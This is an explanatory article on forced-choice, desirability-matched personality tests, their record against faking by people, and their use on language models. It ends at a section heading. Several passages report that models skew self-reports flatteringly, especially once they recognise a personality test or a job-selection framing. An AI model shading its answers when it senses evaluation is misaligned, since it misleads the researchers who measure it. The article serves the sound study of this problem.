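# Forced-choice and desirability-matched questions for assessing the values and traits of AI models

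## What forced-choice questions are and why they are put to AI models

A forced-choice question asks the respondent to choose between or rank two or more statements, so they cannot simply agree with all of them. For example, a respondent might have to decide whether "Respect others" or "Remain calm under pressure" describes them better. Psychologists use the format with people who have a reason to flatter themselves, such as job applicants. Researchers now also use it with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models also tend to rate themselves flatteringly.

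Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, included this pair in a personality test that they built for language models. They first collected ratings, from 1 to 9, of how desirable each statement is in an adult, and both of these statements scored 9.00. They then gave models the statements separately on a Likert rating scale and together as a pair. On the rating scale, the model answers one question about "Respect others" and another about "Remain calm under pressure", each with a number from 1, "very inaccurate", to 7, "very accurate". In the paired version, the model sees both statements and returns a single number, where 1 means that the left one is much more accurate, 7 means that the right one is, and 4 means "about the same". A respondent can give both statements a 7 on the rating scale, but in the paired version, moving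 the answer towards one statement moves it away from the other.

### Self-report and the wish to look good

Both versions are self-report questionnaires: the respondent describes itself, and the tester turns the answers into scores. There are no correct answers to check them against. Most of the work on language models uses questionnaires for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits:

- Openness to experience (curiosity and imagination)
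- Conscientiousness (diligence and order)
- Extraversion (sociability)
- Agreeableness (warmth and consideration)
- Neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress)

Each statement belongs to one trait and has a keying, which is positive if agreeing with the statement raises the trait's score and negative if agreeing lowers it. For example, "Respect others" has positive keying for Agreeableness, and "Remain calm under pressure" has negative keying for Neuroticism.

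Psychologists intended the Big Five as neutral descriptions, but people prefer low Neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits. The appeal of a trait or answer is called its social desirability, and a desirability skew is a shift in self-reports towards the more desirable answers. On a rating scale, a respondent who wants to make a good impression can give high numbers to the nice statements and low numbers to the nasty ones, and so come out as agreeable, diligent, sociable, open and calm without knowing how the test works.

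Forcing a choice does not solve this on its own. If "Respect others" stood opposite "Get back at others", rated 1.03 for desirability, everyone would know which to pick. The questions also need desirability matching, which means building each block (the set of statements compared in one question) from statements with nearly equal ratings. The statements can be equally bad as well as equally good. Okada and colleagues pair "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties", also rated 1.03, so the respondent has to lean towards one of them or call it a tie.

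*Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* points out that this reasoning assumes that the ratings are accurate for the group and that individuals do not differ in what they find desirable. But someone applying to be an air traffic controller might well guess that calm under pressure counts for more than respect for others, whatever the average ratings. Even where the assumptions hold, a choice shows only which statement fits better, not whether either fits well, so simply counting choices gives scores that are only relative to each other (ipsative scores).

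### From handwriting samples to army recruits

The statistical idea is older than the questionnaires. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting, from repeated comparisons of two specimens at a time. An observer's impression of each specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next, so the worse specimen sometimes wins, and the closer the two are, the more often this happens. In the simplest version of the law, the impressions of all specimens fluctuate independently and by the same amount, and the distance between two specimens is

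S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, and x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgments favouring the first. The unit is the standard deviation of the impressions of a single specimen. If the observer prefers the first specimen 84 percent of the time, x₁₂ is about 1 and the specimens are about 1.4 units apart. At 50 percent, the distance is zero. Thurstone allowed no "equal" judgments, and expected the law to work for opinions on disputed public issues as well as for weights and shades of gray.

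In the 1950s, Allen Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Washington, had one group of students rate how desirable various traits were, and compared the ratings with how often a second group claimed those traits for themselves. The two were so closely correlated that it was hard to tell whether the self-descriptions measured personality or just desirability. In response, he developed the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, which uses 225 pairs of statements to cover fifteen needs, such as achievement, order and autonomy. In 210 of the pairs, the two statements describe different needs but are roughly equal in desirability, and each need is paired with every other need twice. The remaining 15 pairs are repeats, which test whether the respondent answers consistently.

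The format suited personnel selection because applicants have an obvious motive to fake. The US military gives one such test, the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS), to people who want to enlist. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2023) report in *Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) Pre-Implementation Documentation* that more than two million applicants have taken it, and that it balances the two options in desirability to mitigate faking. Vergun (2015) reported in *Personality test helps ensure civilians are compatible for Army life* that applicants in the lowest category of the Army's aptitude test could not enlist if they also scored below the 10th percentile on TAPAS. Heather Wolters, an Army research psychologist, told Vergun that the test was "fake resistant". Later meta-analyses of human studies examined whether forced choice resists faking.

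### The main formats

Most of the questions discussed below use one of four formats. The example statements all come from the inventory of Okada and colleagues, who used only graded pairs, so the blocks of three and four are illustrations built from statements rated 8.07 or 8.08.

| Format | Example block | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of two | "Treat all people equally" / "Complete tasks successfully" | The second |
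| Rank three | "Have a good word for everyone" / "Get chores done right away" / "Make friends easily" | Chores, then friends, then good word |
| Most and least | The same three, plus "Carry the conversation to a higher level" | Most: friends. Least: chores |
| Graded pair | "Make plans and stick to them" / "Cheer people up" | 3 (the left is slightly more accurate) |

The formats differ in how much the tester learns from one answer. Picking one of two statements gives one comparison. Ranking three gives three comparisons (first against second, first against third, second against third), and *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) describes this format as a good balance between effort and information. Naming the most and least accurate of three statements amounts to a full ranking. Doing the same with four leaves the middle two unordered, so the tester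 learns five of the six possible comparisons.

A plain choice also doesn't record how strong the preference is. Furr and Fu (2025), in *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items*, note that a respondent may like two statements equally and find the choice hard, and that graded answers address this while giving more reliable scores. They consider grading practical only for pairs. But grading allows the neutral answer that Thurstone had ruled out, and if a respondent answers "about the same" to every pair, the tester learns almost nothing about the traits.

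### The flattering skew in language models

Researchers give personality questionnaires to language models to get a compact description of how a model tends to respond, for instance to compare models or to check that a chatbot keeps to its assigned character. They can do this without believing that a model has a personality. Okada and colleagues interpret the scores as response tendencies under standard prompts, not as evidence of human-like inner dispositions. But even a description of tendencies will be inaccurate if testing changes how the model responds.

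Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that it does. They took a 100-item Big Five questionnaire with a five-point rating scale and varied how many of the questions a model saw at once. Each batch went into a fresh session, so the model had no access to the earlier ones. If a model's answers depended only on the content of each statement, the size of the batch would make no difference. For GPT-4, it made a large one:

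| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five traits moved in the flattering direction, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. That shift would move an average person to roughly the 88th percentile. The other models moved the same way. Between batches of one and batches of ten, the average shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and only 0.18 for the older Llama 2, compared with 1.06 for GPT-4.

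Salecha and colleagues think this happens because larger batches make it clear that the questions are a personality test. Shown five random questions from the questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. When GPT-4 was told in the prompt that this was a Big Five survey, its answers shifted even when it was given only one question, by about as much as they did with batches of five. The second result is more telling because it counts against the explanation that earlier answers in a long batch influence later ones.

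Another possible explanation was acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. To test it, the researchers reworded the whole questionnaire so that agreement counted against each trait. Acquiescence alone should then have lowered scores on the four desirable traits. Instead, the skew persisted at 0.54 standard deviations, about half its original size. Paraphrasing the statements, shuffling them and changing the randomness of the model's output made little difference.

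Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) that models absorb the skew from human text and from the final stage of training, which rewards responses that people rate highly. The experiments do not test this guess.

The experiment measures how much the answers change, not how accurate they are. GPT-4's baseline scores on single questions all lie fairly close to 3, the middle of the scale, and may reflect noncommittal answers rather than a more honest profile.

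These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. In December 2025 Okada and colleagues gave nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a rating-scale questionnaire under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to give the best possible impression. Under the second instruction, scores shifted in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, and every shift was statistically significant. Because the prompt asked for a good impression, this result shows how easily models can skew their answers on a rating scale, but not how much they do so unprompted.

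Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, come closer to testing whether models make themselves look good without being asked. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3, for the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. In the baseline condition, they told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In another, they presented the test as part of the selection process for a job at a psychological treatment center, without telling the models to look good. Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism in the job condition than at baseline, and all seven scored lower on psychopathy, although some baseline scores were already low.

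Popa and colleagues used questions that each described a situation and offered four responses, two expressing the dark trait and two not, instead of a rating scale. The skew appeared even in this format, presumably because it was easy to tell which options were flattering. This fits the view that a choice format offers little protection against skew unless the options are matched for desirability. But the job prompt mentioned a healthcare setting, so some of the shift may come from models answering as a suitable healthcare worker would, which is closer to playing a part than to self-flattery.

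### The model itself or a character it plays

Studies of language models use questionnaires for two purposes, and results for one do not necessarily apply to the other. Salecha and colleagues wanted to measure a model's default self-description, the answers it gives when the prompt assigns it no character. Nobody knows the right answers in that case, so a researcher can only check whether the model's answers change with the format or setting, or compare them with its behavior elsewhere.

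Okada and colleagues measured personas instead. They generated 50 artificial people, each with a known Big Five profile, turned each profile into a short description, and told the model to answer as that person would. The correlation between the test scores and the original profiles, known as recovery, indicates how well the questionnaire captures the intended personality. They needed known profiles for comparison because, without them, a format that pushed every answer to the middle of the scale would appear to have removed the skew.

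Models have not always been able to play a persona well. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) describes a test in which models had to answer a Big Five questionnaire as someone high or low on a given trait. None did so consistently across all five traits, although the GPT models could separate high from low Extraversion. Poor recovery of a persona's assigned traits can therefore result from the model's acting as well as from the questionnaire.

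Even if a test accurately recovers the traits of all 50 invented people, the same model may still describe itself as flatteringly as before. A prompt that describes a rude and disorganized person permits the model to choose unflattering statements, but the model has no such permission when it answers without a persona.

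## How well the format has resisted faking by people

Okada and colleagues justify trying forced choice on language models by its record with people, citing three meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. All three measure faking by how much average scores rise when people have a reason to flatter themselves. They report an effect size, d, which is this rise divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A d of 0.5 would move the average person to about the 69th percentile of the honest group, and a format nobody could fake would have a d of zero.

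To measure faking, some researchers ask volunteers to answer honestly, then ask them, or a separate group, to make the best possible impression. Others compare real job applicants with people who had nothing to gain from the test, such as current employees. Instructed faking shows how far people can push their scores. Applicant data are closer to what people really do, but Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021), in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, point out that applicants and employees can also differ for other reasons, such as who got hired and who has since left.

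### What the meta-analyses found

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) reports the most favorable result, which suggests that forced choice nearly solves the problem of faking. Across real and simulated situations, forced-choice scores were inflated by only 0.06 overall when the stakes were high rather than low. According to *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?* (Wetzel, Frick and Brown, 2020), the analysis covered 43 studies, and inflation ranged from zero for Neuroticism and Openness to 0.23 for Conscientiousness. An older meta-analysis of applicants who took rating-scale tests had found inflation between 0.11 and 0.45.

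But the 0.06 depends heavily on a single study. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, note that more than 120,000 of the participants came from one study of TAPAS, the US military's personality test. The "honest" group in that study took TAPAS alongside other tests that counted towards their selection, and nobody told them that TAPAS was only for research. They probably tried to look good too, which would make the difference between the groups small whatever the format.

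Martínez and Salgado then did their own meta-analysis of 82 samples and 106,266 people. The table shows their results for job applicants next to the rating-scale figures they averaged from two older meta-analyses. Positive numbers mean applicants scored higher.

| Trait | Applicants in the forced-choice samples | Forced choice (d) | Rating scale (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability (low Neuroticism) | 2,510 | −0.10 | 0.34 |
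| Extraversion | 8,090 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Openness | 93,807 | −0.21 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 88,851 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Conscientiousness | 95,104 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

They conclude that faking has no practical effect on forced-choice scores in real hiring, except for a modest effect on Conscientiousness. That exception is important because Conscientiousness is the Big Five trait that best predicts job performance, so applicants have the most reason to fake it. Forced choice barely reduced the inflation in Conscientiousness scores.

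The comparison is also loose, because the two columns of results come from different people who took different tests for different jobs. Martínez and Salgado's figures seem to have the same weakness they criticized in the earlier analysis. Their 11 samples for Openness contain 37 times as many people as their 12 for emotional stability, so one or a few very large samples must dominate the Openness result.

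*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) avoided the mismatch by including only studies that used matched versions of a test in both formats. Scores rose by 0.41 with forced choice and by 0.75 with ratings of single statements. For traits that were desirable in the context, they rose by 0.61 and 0.99. In this comparison, the most trustworthy of the three, forced choice removed a little under half of the inflation overall and somewhat less on the desirable traits.

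### Why a small average can hide a lot of faking

With forced choice, people have to decide which traits to promote at the expense of others. Huber and colleagues saw this happen in an experiment with 290 American workers, who took a test of 15 work-related traits twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job. Some rated single statements on a scale, and others chose between paired statements with similar desirability. These are some of the changes, in standard deviations of the honest scores:

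| Trait | Rating scale | Closely matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Ambition | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Drive | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Structure (orderliness) | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity (compassion) | 0.52 | −0.21 |
| Awareness (social skill) | 0.64 | −0.22 |
| Average of all 15 traits | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The average fell by two thirds, but people still raised their scores for cooperativeness and ambition by a lot. This lowered their scores on traits they presumably considered less useful to an employer.

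A study that reports only the average shift can miss faking on a fully ipsative test. The total over all traits is fixed, so a gain on one trait means a loss on another, and the average change is zero no matter how much people fake. Martínez and Salgado's data include six small samples, totaling 366 people, who took ipsative tests under both instructions. When they were told to fake, their Conscientiousness scores rose by 1.08 and Extraversion by 0.87, while Agreeableness fell by 0.49. The comparable rise in Conscientiousness on rating scales was 0.51, so these tests were easier to fake than a rating scale on the trait that mattered most.

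Cao (2016), in *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures*, found a similar pattern for vocational interests in an experiment with 1,559 people. Respondents exaggerated their interest in whatever kind of work matched the job they were supposed to want. Forced choice reduced exaggeration of other interests but not of that one.

### How closely the statements have to match

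Cao and Drasgow found that forced-choice tests resisted faking better when test developers had balanced the statements for desirability. Wetzel and colleagues tested this directly by randomly assigning 1,867 people in Germany to one of three versions of a Big Five questionnaire. One group rated statements individually. A second ranked statements in 20 blocks of three, each matched for desirability. The third ranked the same blocks, except that in seven the researchers had replaced a neutral or undesirable statement with a desirable one. One matched block contained "I am not interested in other people's problems", "I am a loner" and "I dislike myself". The altered version replaced "I am a loner" with "I warm up to others quickly", which makes it fairly obvious which statement to rank first.

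Everyone first answered honestly, and later answered again as if applying to a Master's program in psychology that wanted conscientious, outgoing and emotionally stable students. The rating-scale group inflated every trait more than the fully matched group did, by between 0.49 and 0.93 standard deviations. The forced-choice version with altered blocks also allowed more inflation than the fully matched version, by 0.21 standard deviations for Conscientiousness, 0.38 for Extraversion and 0.67 for Agreeableness. The Agreeableness figure probably overstates the benefit of matching, because Agreeableness scores did not change in the fully matched version and the researchers suspect that this version didn't measure the trait well.

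A few questions with an obviously more desirable answer noticeably weaken a test's resistance to faking, but it is less clear that very fine matching helps. Huber and colleagues had a desirability value between 0 and 1 for each statement, and compared pairs whose values could differ by up to 0.20 with pairs limited to a difference of 0.10. The average inflation was 0.28 with the looser limit and 0.27 with the stricter one.

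One reason may be that when general desirability no longer separates the options, people consider what the employer wants instead. Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues (2021), in *Spotting the "Ideal" Personality Response*, measured how far 436 people agreed on the answer an ideal applicant would give. A perfectly matched block has no ideal answer, so people should not agree on one. They still agreed slightly in the most closely matched blocks, and noticeably more as the matching got worse. Even in the closely matched blocks, the desirability of the statements differed between jobs, so matching statements once for people in general does not match them for any particular job.

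Li (2024), in *Forced-choice personality measurement to reduce faking in personnel selection*, found signs that larger blocks of statements are harder to fake, especially when respondents pick the most and least accurate statements and when the statements in the block are generally undesirable. If that holds up, pairs, which Okada and colleagues used for language models, are the easiest to fake.

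### What faking and matching do to accuracy

Lower inflation is only useful if the scores still reflect the person's traits. Here the human evidence is much less encouraging.

Wetzel and colleagues found that matched blocks made score inflation much smaller but preserved no more information than a rating scale when people faked. Correlations between people's faked and honest scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.36 across traits in the fully matched version and from 0.19 to 0.31 on the rating scale, so faked scores were weak predictors of honest ones in both formats. The researchers also correlated the scores with other facts about people's lives, such as their health, social activities and life satisfaction. Under honest instructions, the average correlation was 0.19 for the fully matched version, 0.26 for the altered version and 0.22 for the rating scale. When people faked, it fell to about 0.10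 in all three.

Speer and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after pooling many studies. The two formats predicted outcomes about equally well overall, but forced choice did better when people were faking. Scores from the two formats correlated at 0.73 when people took both honestly and at 0.59 when they faked the forced-choice version. Wetzel and colleagues' faking instruction described the ideal candidate in detail, which may have led people to ignore their own personality more than they otherwise would. But Cao's experiment on vocational interests also found no advantage for forced choice. Faking made the fit between interests and job less predictive, and forced choice did not reduce this loss.

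Results from Huber and colleagues help explain why such studies can disagree. On average, rating-scale scores predicted self-reported job performance, school grades and similar outcomes just as well when people faked (0.15) as when they were honest (0.15). Closely matched pairs did about as well (0.14), and looser pairs did worse (0.09). But when people faked the rating scale, a single general factor accounted for 61 percent of the variation in their trait scores, up from 36 percent when they were honest. The researchers think the test had started to measure how well people understood what a good employee looks like, which also helps predict how they do at work. When the researchers removed the general factor statistically, the predictive power of the faked rating scale fell to 0.01, compared with 0.07 for the closely matched pairs and 0.05 for the looser ones.

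In this experiment, forced choice has a small advantage for a researcher who wants to know whether a respondent is agreeable or merely good at guessing what the tester would like, although 0.07 is still not much information. An employer may not care about this distinction if the score predicts performance either way.

Matching also has a drawback even when nobody is faking. In *It's All Relative*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) analyzed 49 samples of people who had taken comparable forced-choice and rating-scale tests, to find out how ipsative forced-choice scores are in practice. Scores are ipsative to the extent that a person's score on one trait depends on their scores on the others. Picking a statement for one trait means passing over a statement for another, which lowers the correlations between traits, so they measured ipsativity by comparing those correlations with the ones from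 rating scales.

Most of the tests were partly ipsative, and matching the statements in a block for desirability made this more likely. The more ipsative tests showed smaller shifts when people faked, but also had weaker construct validity, meaning they were worse at measuring the intended traits. Statistical scoring based on item response theory reduced the problem compared with adding up choices, but removed it only when some blocks were unbalanced in desirability.

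This leaves test developers with a trade-off, because unbalanced blocks are the easiest to fake. The experiment by Wetzel and colleagues is consistent with this. Their altered version was easier to fake than the fully matched one, but when people answered honestly, its scores correlated somewhat better with measures of their lives (0.26 against 0.19), although the margins of error overlap. If Chawota and colleagues are right, part of the faking resistance in the older meta-analyses comes from ipsativity, because an ipsative test can't register a general rise in scores, including one caused by faking.

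### What carries over to language models

The format has resisted faking by people well enough to be worth trying on models. From the human results, it is reasonable to expect that it would cut score inflation by about half, but that the most attractive traits would still be inflated and the remaining scores might not be accurate. How much of this carries over depends on whether models distort their answers as people do.

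Nearly all the evidence for forced choice comes from people who had been told to make a good impression or who wanted a job, so any faking was deliberate. By contrast, the models that Salecha and colleagues tested skewed their answers without being asked to. GPT-4's answers shifted by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, more than the 0.75 that Speer and colleagues report for people faking on rating scales. The comparison is rough because GPT-4's baseline was noncommittal, but it suggests that a model can skew its answers at least as much as a determined job applicant, perhaps without anything like an intention.

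Research on people offers little evidence about this kind of uninstructed skew. The nearest equivalent is another part of the experiment by Huber and colleagues, in which 362 people were told that they might win a $10 bonus if they had the traits employers want, but that false answers could disqualify them. Their scores were only 0.13 higher than the honest group's on the rating scale, and 0.04 to 0.08 higher with forced choice. The difference between formats was not statistically significant, because there was hardly any inflation for forced choice to reduce.

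People's ability to fake is also limited by how well they understand what the tester wants. Hogrefe, a publisher of psychological tests, notes that applicants have always differed in how well they can manage the impression they make, and that language models reduce the effort needed to fake well. In *Can a Computer Outfake a Human?*, Phillips and Robie (2024) told GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper to answer two personality tests so as to get a particular job. One test used single statements, which people find fairly easy to fake, and the other used a forced-choice format, which is harder to fake. GPT-4 did best on both.

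All four systems are long out of date, so their ranking is only of historical interest, but the result still shows that a language model could already pick out the better answer in a format designed to hide it. Forced choice can still reduce how much a model gains from faking, even if the model fakes better than people both in that format and when rating single statements. Deeper Signals, a company that sells personality tests, reports that ChatGPT models outscored students in research of this kind but were less able to manipulate forced choices between phrases than single statements.

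Wetzel and colleagues have data that bear on how much a perfect faker could gain. They asked experts to fill in the questionnaires exactly as the imaginary Master's program would have wanted, and compared the results with those of the real participants. The figures are for Conscientiousness:

| Version | Real participants, faking (d) | Expert "ideal" answers (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 1.62 | 3.06 |
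| Some blocks unmatched | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| All blocks matched | 0.47 | 0.74 |

On the rating scale, participants inflated their scores by only a little over half of what was possible, so a more skilled faker could inflate them far more. With matched blocks, even the experts could raise the score by only 0.74. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the structure of the test rather than from respondents being lazy or confused. Participants' scores on a short intelligence test were also practically unrelated to how closely they matched the experts' profile in either forced-choice version.

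But the experts did not always agree on the ideal ranking in a matched block. Such disagreements tend to cancel out across people, but a single model might judge more consistently which of two good statements people would slightly prefer. If it applied that judgment throughout a long test, small differences in desirability could add up.

The job problem that Hughes and colleagues identified may also be worse for chatbots. AI companies train them for what amounts to one job, being a helpful and inoffensive assistant. That training might favor "Respect others" over "Remain calm under pressure", even though raters found the two equally desirable in an adult. The model's choice would then partly reflect which virtue its training rewarded more, and this could happen without the model inferring what the tester wants.

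The theory behind the format, as Martínez and Salgado describe it, is that people who can't tell which answer looks best will choose the one that describes them best. The weak correlations between honest and faked scores suggest that people often don't. People can at least draw on their habits and memories, but a model with no assigned character may have no stable self-description to use, and could decide a close choice by something irrelevant, such as which statement comes first.

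## Rating how desirable each statement is and pairing the statements

Building a matched forced-choice test requires a pool of statements, a desirability rating for each, and a rule for which statements can be paired. Okada and colleagues published their prompts, their ratings and all 30 pairs, so readers can check each decision.

### Rating the statements

They took their statements from a public-domain Big Five questionnaire of 100 statements that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1999. They kept 98 and dropped two about voting, because how people vote also depends on their politics, their country's institutions and whether they are eligible. The 98 include "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists", although politics presumably affects that answer too.

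Test developers usually ask a panel of people for the desirability ratings. Okada and colleagues instead asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using the wording of older studies with human raters, they asked how desirable each characteristic is "for an adult person", from 1 (very undesirable) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (very desirable). Each prompt listed 25 statements, so four prompts covered the original 100. They did this 30 times with each model, shuffling the statements every time, and averaged the 60 ratings of each statement.

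Ratings from two runs of the same model correlated at about 0.98, and the average ratings of the two models correlated at 0.993. To check whether the models also agreed with people, the researchers had them rate 100 English adjectives that people had rated in an earlier study. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.95.

Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025), in *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*, found the same correlation for an older model. They had about 15 people and GPT-4o rate each of 876 German words that people use to describe each other, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95. A smaller model, which Björn Hommel trained in 2023 to predict desirability, reached 0.92 on words from its training data but only 0.65 on about 500 new ones. Hommel had originally reported 0.80 for new questionnaire items.

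That drop is a reason for caution about the larger models too. Leistner and colleagues could not find out which words were in GPT-4o's training data, and assumed that all of them were. The human ratings that Okada and colleagues used as their benchmark have been online since 2022, so they may be in the training data of GPT-5 and Gemini.

A correlation of 0.95 is also weaker evidence of good matching than it seems. Leistner and colleagues found that desirability ratings form two clusters, one of good words and one of bad words. A rater who could only tell the clusters apart would agree fairly well with people, but matching requires distinguishing between statements in the same cluster.

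A correlation of 0.95 leaves an error of about 0.31 standard deviations (√(1 − 0.95²)), and the ratings of the 60 statements in the finished test have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If the correlation for statements is the same as for adjectives, the models would typically miss the human average by roughly 0.9 points, though some of that would be noise in the human ratings. Okada and colleagues matched the statements in each pair to within 0.03 points on average, much more precisely than they could have known how desirable people find them.

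Another problem is that ratings can't go beyond the ends of the scale. Leistner and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave more extreme ratings than people did. In Okada and colleagues' data, "Respect others", "Remain calm under pressure", "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" all average 9.00, which is only possible if all 60 ratings were 9. The two pairs made from these statements have a measured gap of zero, but one statement in a pair could be noticeably more desirable than the other without the ratings showing it.

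### Choosing the pairs

Ninety-eight statements can form 4,753 different pairs, and choosing 30 of them by hand would leave a lot to chance. Okada and colleagues gave the task to an optimization program, with these rules:

- Each statement appears at most once.
- The two statements in a pair belong to different traits.
- Each of the five traits appears 12 times, and each of the ten combinations of two traits appears three times.
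- Between 40 and 60 percent of the pairs are mixed, meaning that one statement has positive keying and the other negative.
- Within each trait, at least 30 percent of the statements have positive keying and at least 30 percent have negative keying.

Many sets of 30 pairs satisfy these rules. The program chose among them in two stages. If sⱼ and sₖ are the desirability ratings of the two statements in a pair, the first stage is:

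minimize m, where |sⱼ − sₖ| ≤ m for every chosen pair

This finds the set whose worst pair is as good as possible. The smallest achievable value, m*, came out at 0.18. But the first stage ignores every pair except the worst, so it cannot distinguish a set with gaps of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18 from one with gaps of 0.18, 0.02 and 0.02. The second stage does:

minimize the sum of (sⱼ − sₖ)² over all chosen pairs, with no gap larger than m*

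In the example, the sums are 0.097 and 0.033, so the program would choose the second set. Reversing the stages could have produced a slightly better total but left one badly matched pair, which a respondent could exploit.

The finished inventory has an average gap of 0.03. In 16 of the pairs, both statements describe the desirable end of a trait, and in the other 14, both describe the undesirable end. These five pairs cover most of the range:

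| First statement | Rating | Second statement | Rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept people as they are (Agreeableness, +) | 8.75 | Enjoy hearing new ideas (Openness, +) | 8.75 | 0.00 |
| Believe that others have good intentions (Agreeableness, +) | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully (Openness, +) | 7.62 | 0.18 |
| Don't talk a lot (Extraversion, −) | 4.98 | Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists (Openness, −) | 4.90 | 0.08 |
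| Avoid contacts with others (Extraversion, −) | 2.17 | Fear for the worst (Neuroticism, +) | 2.17 | 0.00 |
| Cut others to pieces (Agreeableness, −) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (Neuroticism, +) | 1.02 | 0.02 |

(The second gap is 0.18 and not 0.19 because of rounding.)

The last pair shows how a tiny gap can be misleading. With 60 ratings per statement, a difference of 0.02 is a single point in the totals. But most people would probably rather admit to "Dislike myself", which is about unhappiness, than to "Cut others to pieces", which is about cruelty. The ratings don't reflect this because both are at the bottom of the scale, where there is no room for them to differ.

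### What a tolerance of two points lets through

In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an earlier forced-choice test for language models and were much less strict. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the "social desirability" of each of the 120 statements in a Big Five questionnaire from 1 to 10 and explain the rating. Each model rated every statement ten times. They used the median across the models as each statement's desirability, which limits the influence of any one unusual rater.

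They then sorted the statements by hand into blocks of three. Each block had to cover three different traits, and its ratings had to lie within two points of each other. They made five versions of the test, each using all 120 statements in 40 blocks, and gave every statement new partners in each version. Averaging over the versions reduces the influence of any one odd combination. But because every version used all 120 statements, they had to place even the ones that were hard to match, while Okada and colleagues could leave out 38 of their 98.

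For comparison, Escudero, Sorrel and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Optimization Algorithms for Forced-Choice Questionnaire Assembly*, describe a gap of half a point on a five-point scale as a common limit in tests for people. They relax it for mixed pairs, which are harder to match. Since the scales differ in length, the last column gives each gap as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest ratings:

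| Test | Rating scale | Largest gap | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okada and colleagues | 1 to 9 | 0.18 | 2% |
| Human tests, equally keyed pairs | 1 to 5 | 0.50 | 13% |
| Escudero and colleagues, mixed pairs | 1 to 5 | 0.75 | 19% |
| Li and colleagues | 1 to 10 | 2.00 | 22% |

On Okada and colleagues' desirability scale, a tolerance of 22 percent is about 1.8 points. That would allow a block of "Shirk my duties" (rated 1.03), "Worry about things" (2.70) and "Keep others at a distance" (2.70), in which a respondent who wanted to look good would easily choose to rank "Shirk my duties" last. The same tolerance would also allow "Get chores done right away" (8.07) next to "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45).

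Such gaps probably aren't random, so they wouldn't partly cancel out over 40 blocks as random gaps would. Some traits have a stronger moral flavor than others. In Okada and colleagues' inventory, statements describing high Conscientiousness have an average rating of 8.4, and those describing high Extraversion have 7.7. Statements describing low Conscientiousness, such as being careless, average 1.8, while those describing low Extraversion, such as being quiet, average 3.2. With loose matching, a flattering respondent would tend to choose Conscientiousness over Extraversion in the good blocks and reject carelessness before quietness in the bad ones. Both habits would raise Conscientiousness scores and lower Extraversion scores. Li and colleagues found high Conscientiousness and low Extraversion in their models. They suggest that the low Extraversion is accurate because models have no social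 life, but leftover differences in desirability could produce the same pattern.

Li and colleagues also collected ratings of 37 of the statements in both the first and the second person ("I" and "you"). In about 8 percent of the comparisons, changing the pronoun shifted a model's rating by more than one point, which is half the tolerance.

### Mixed keying against matching

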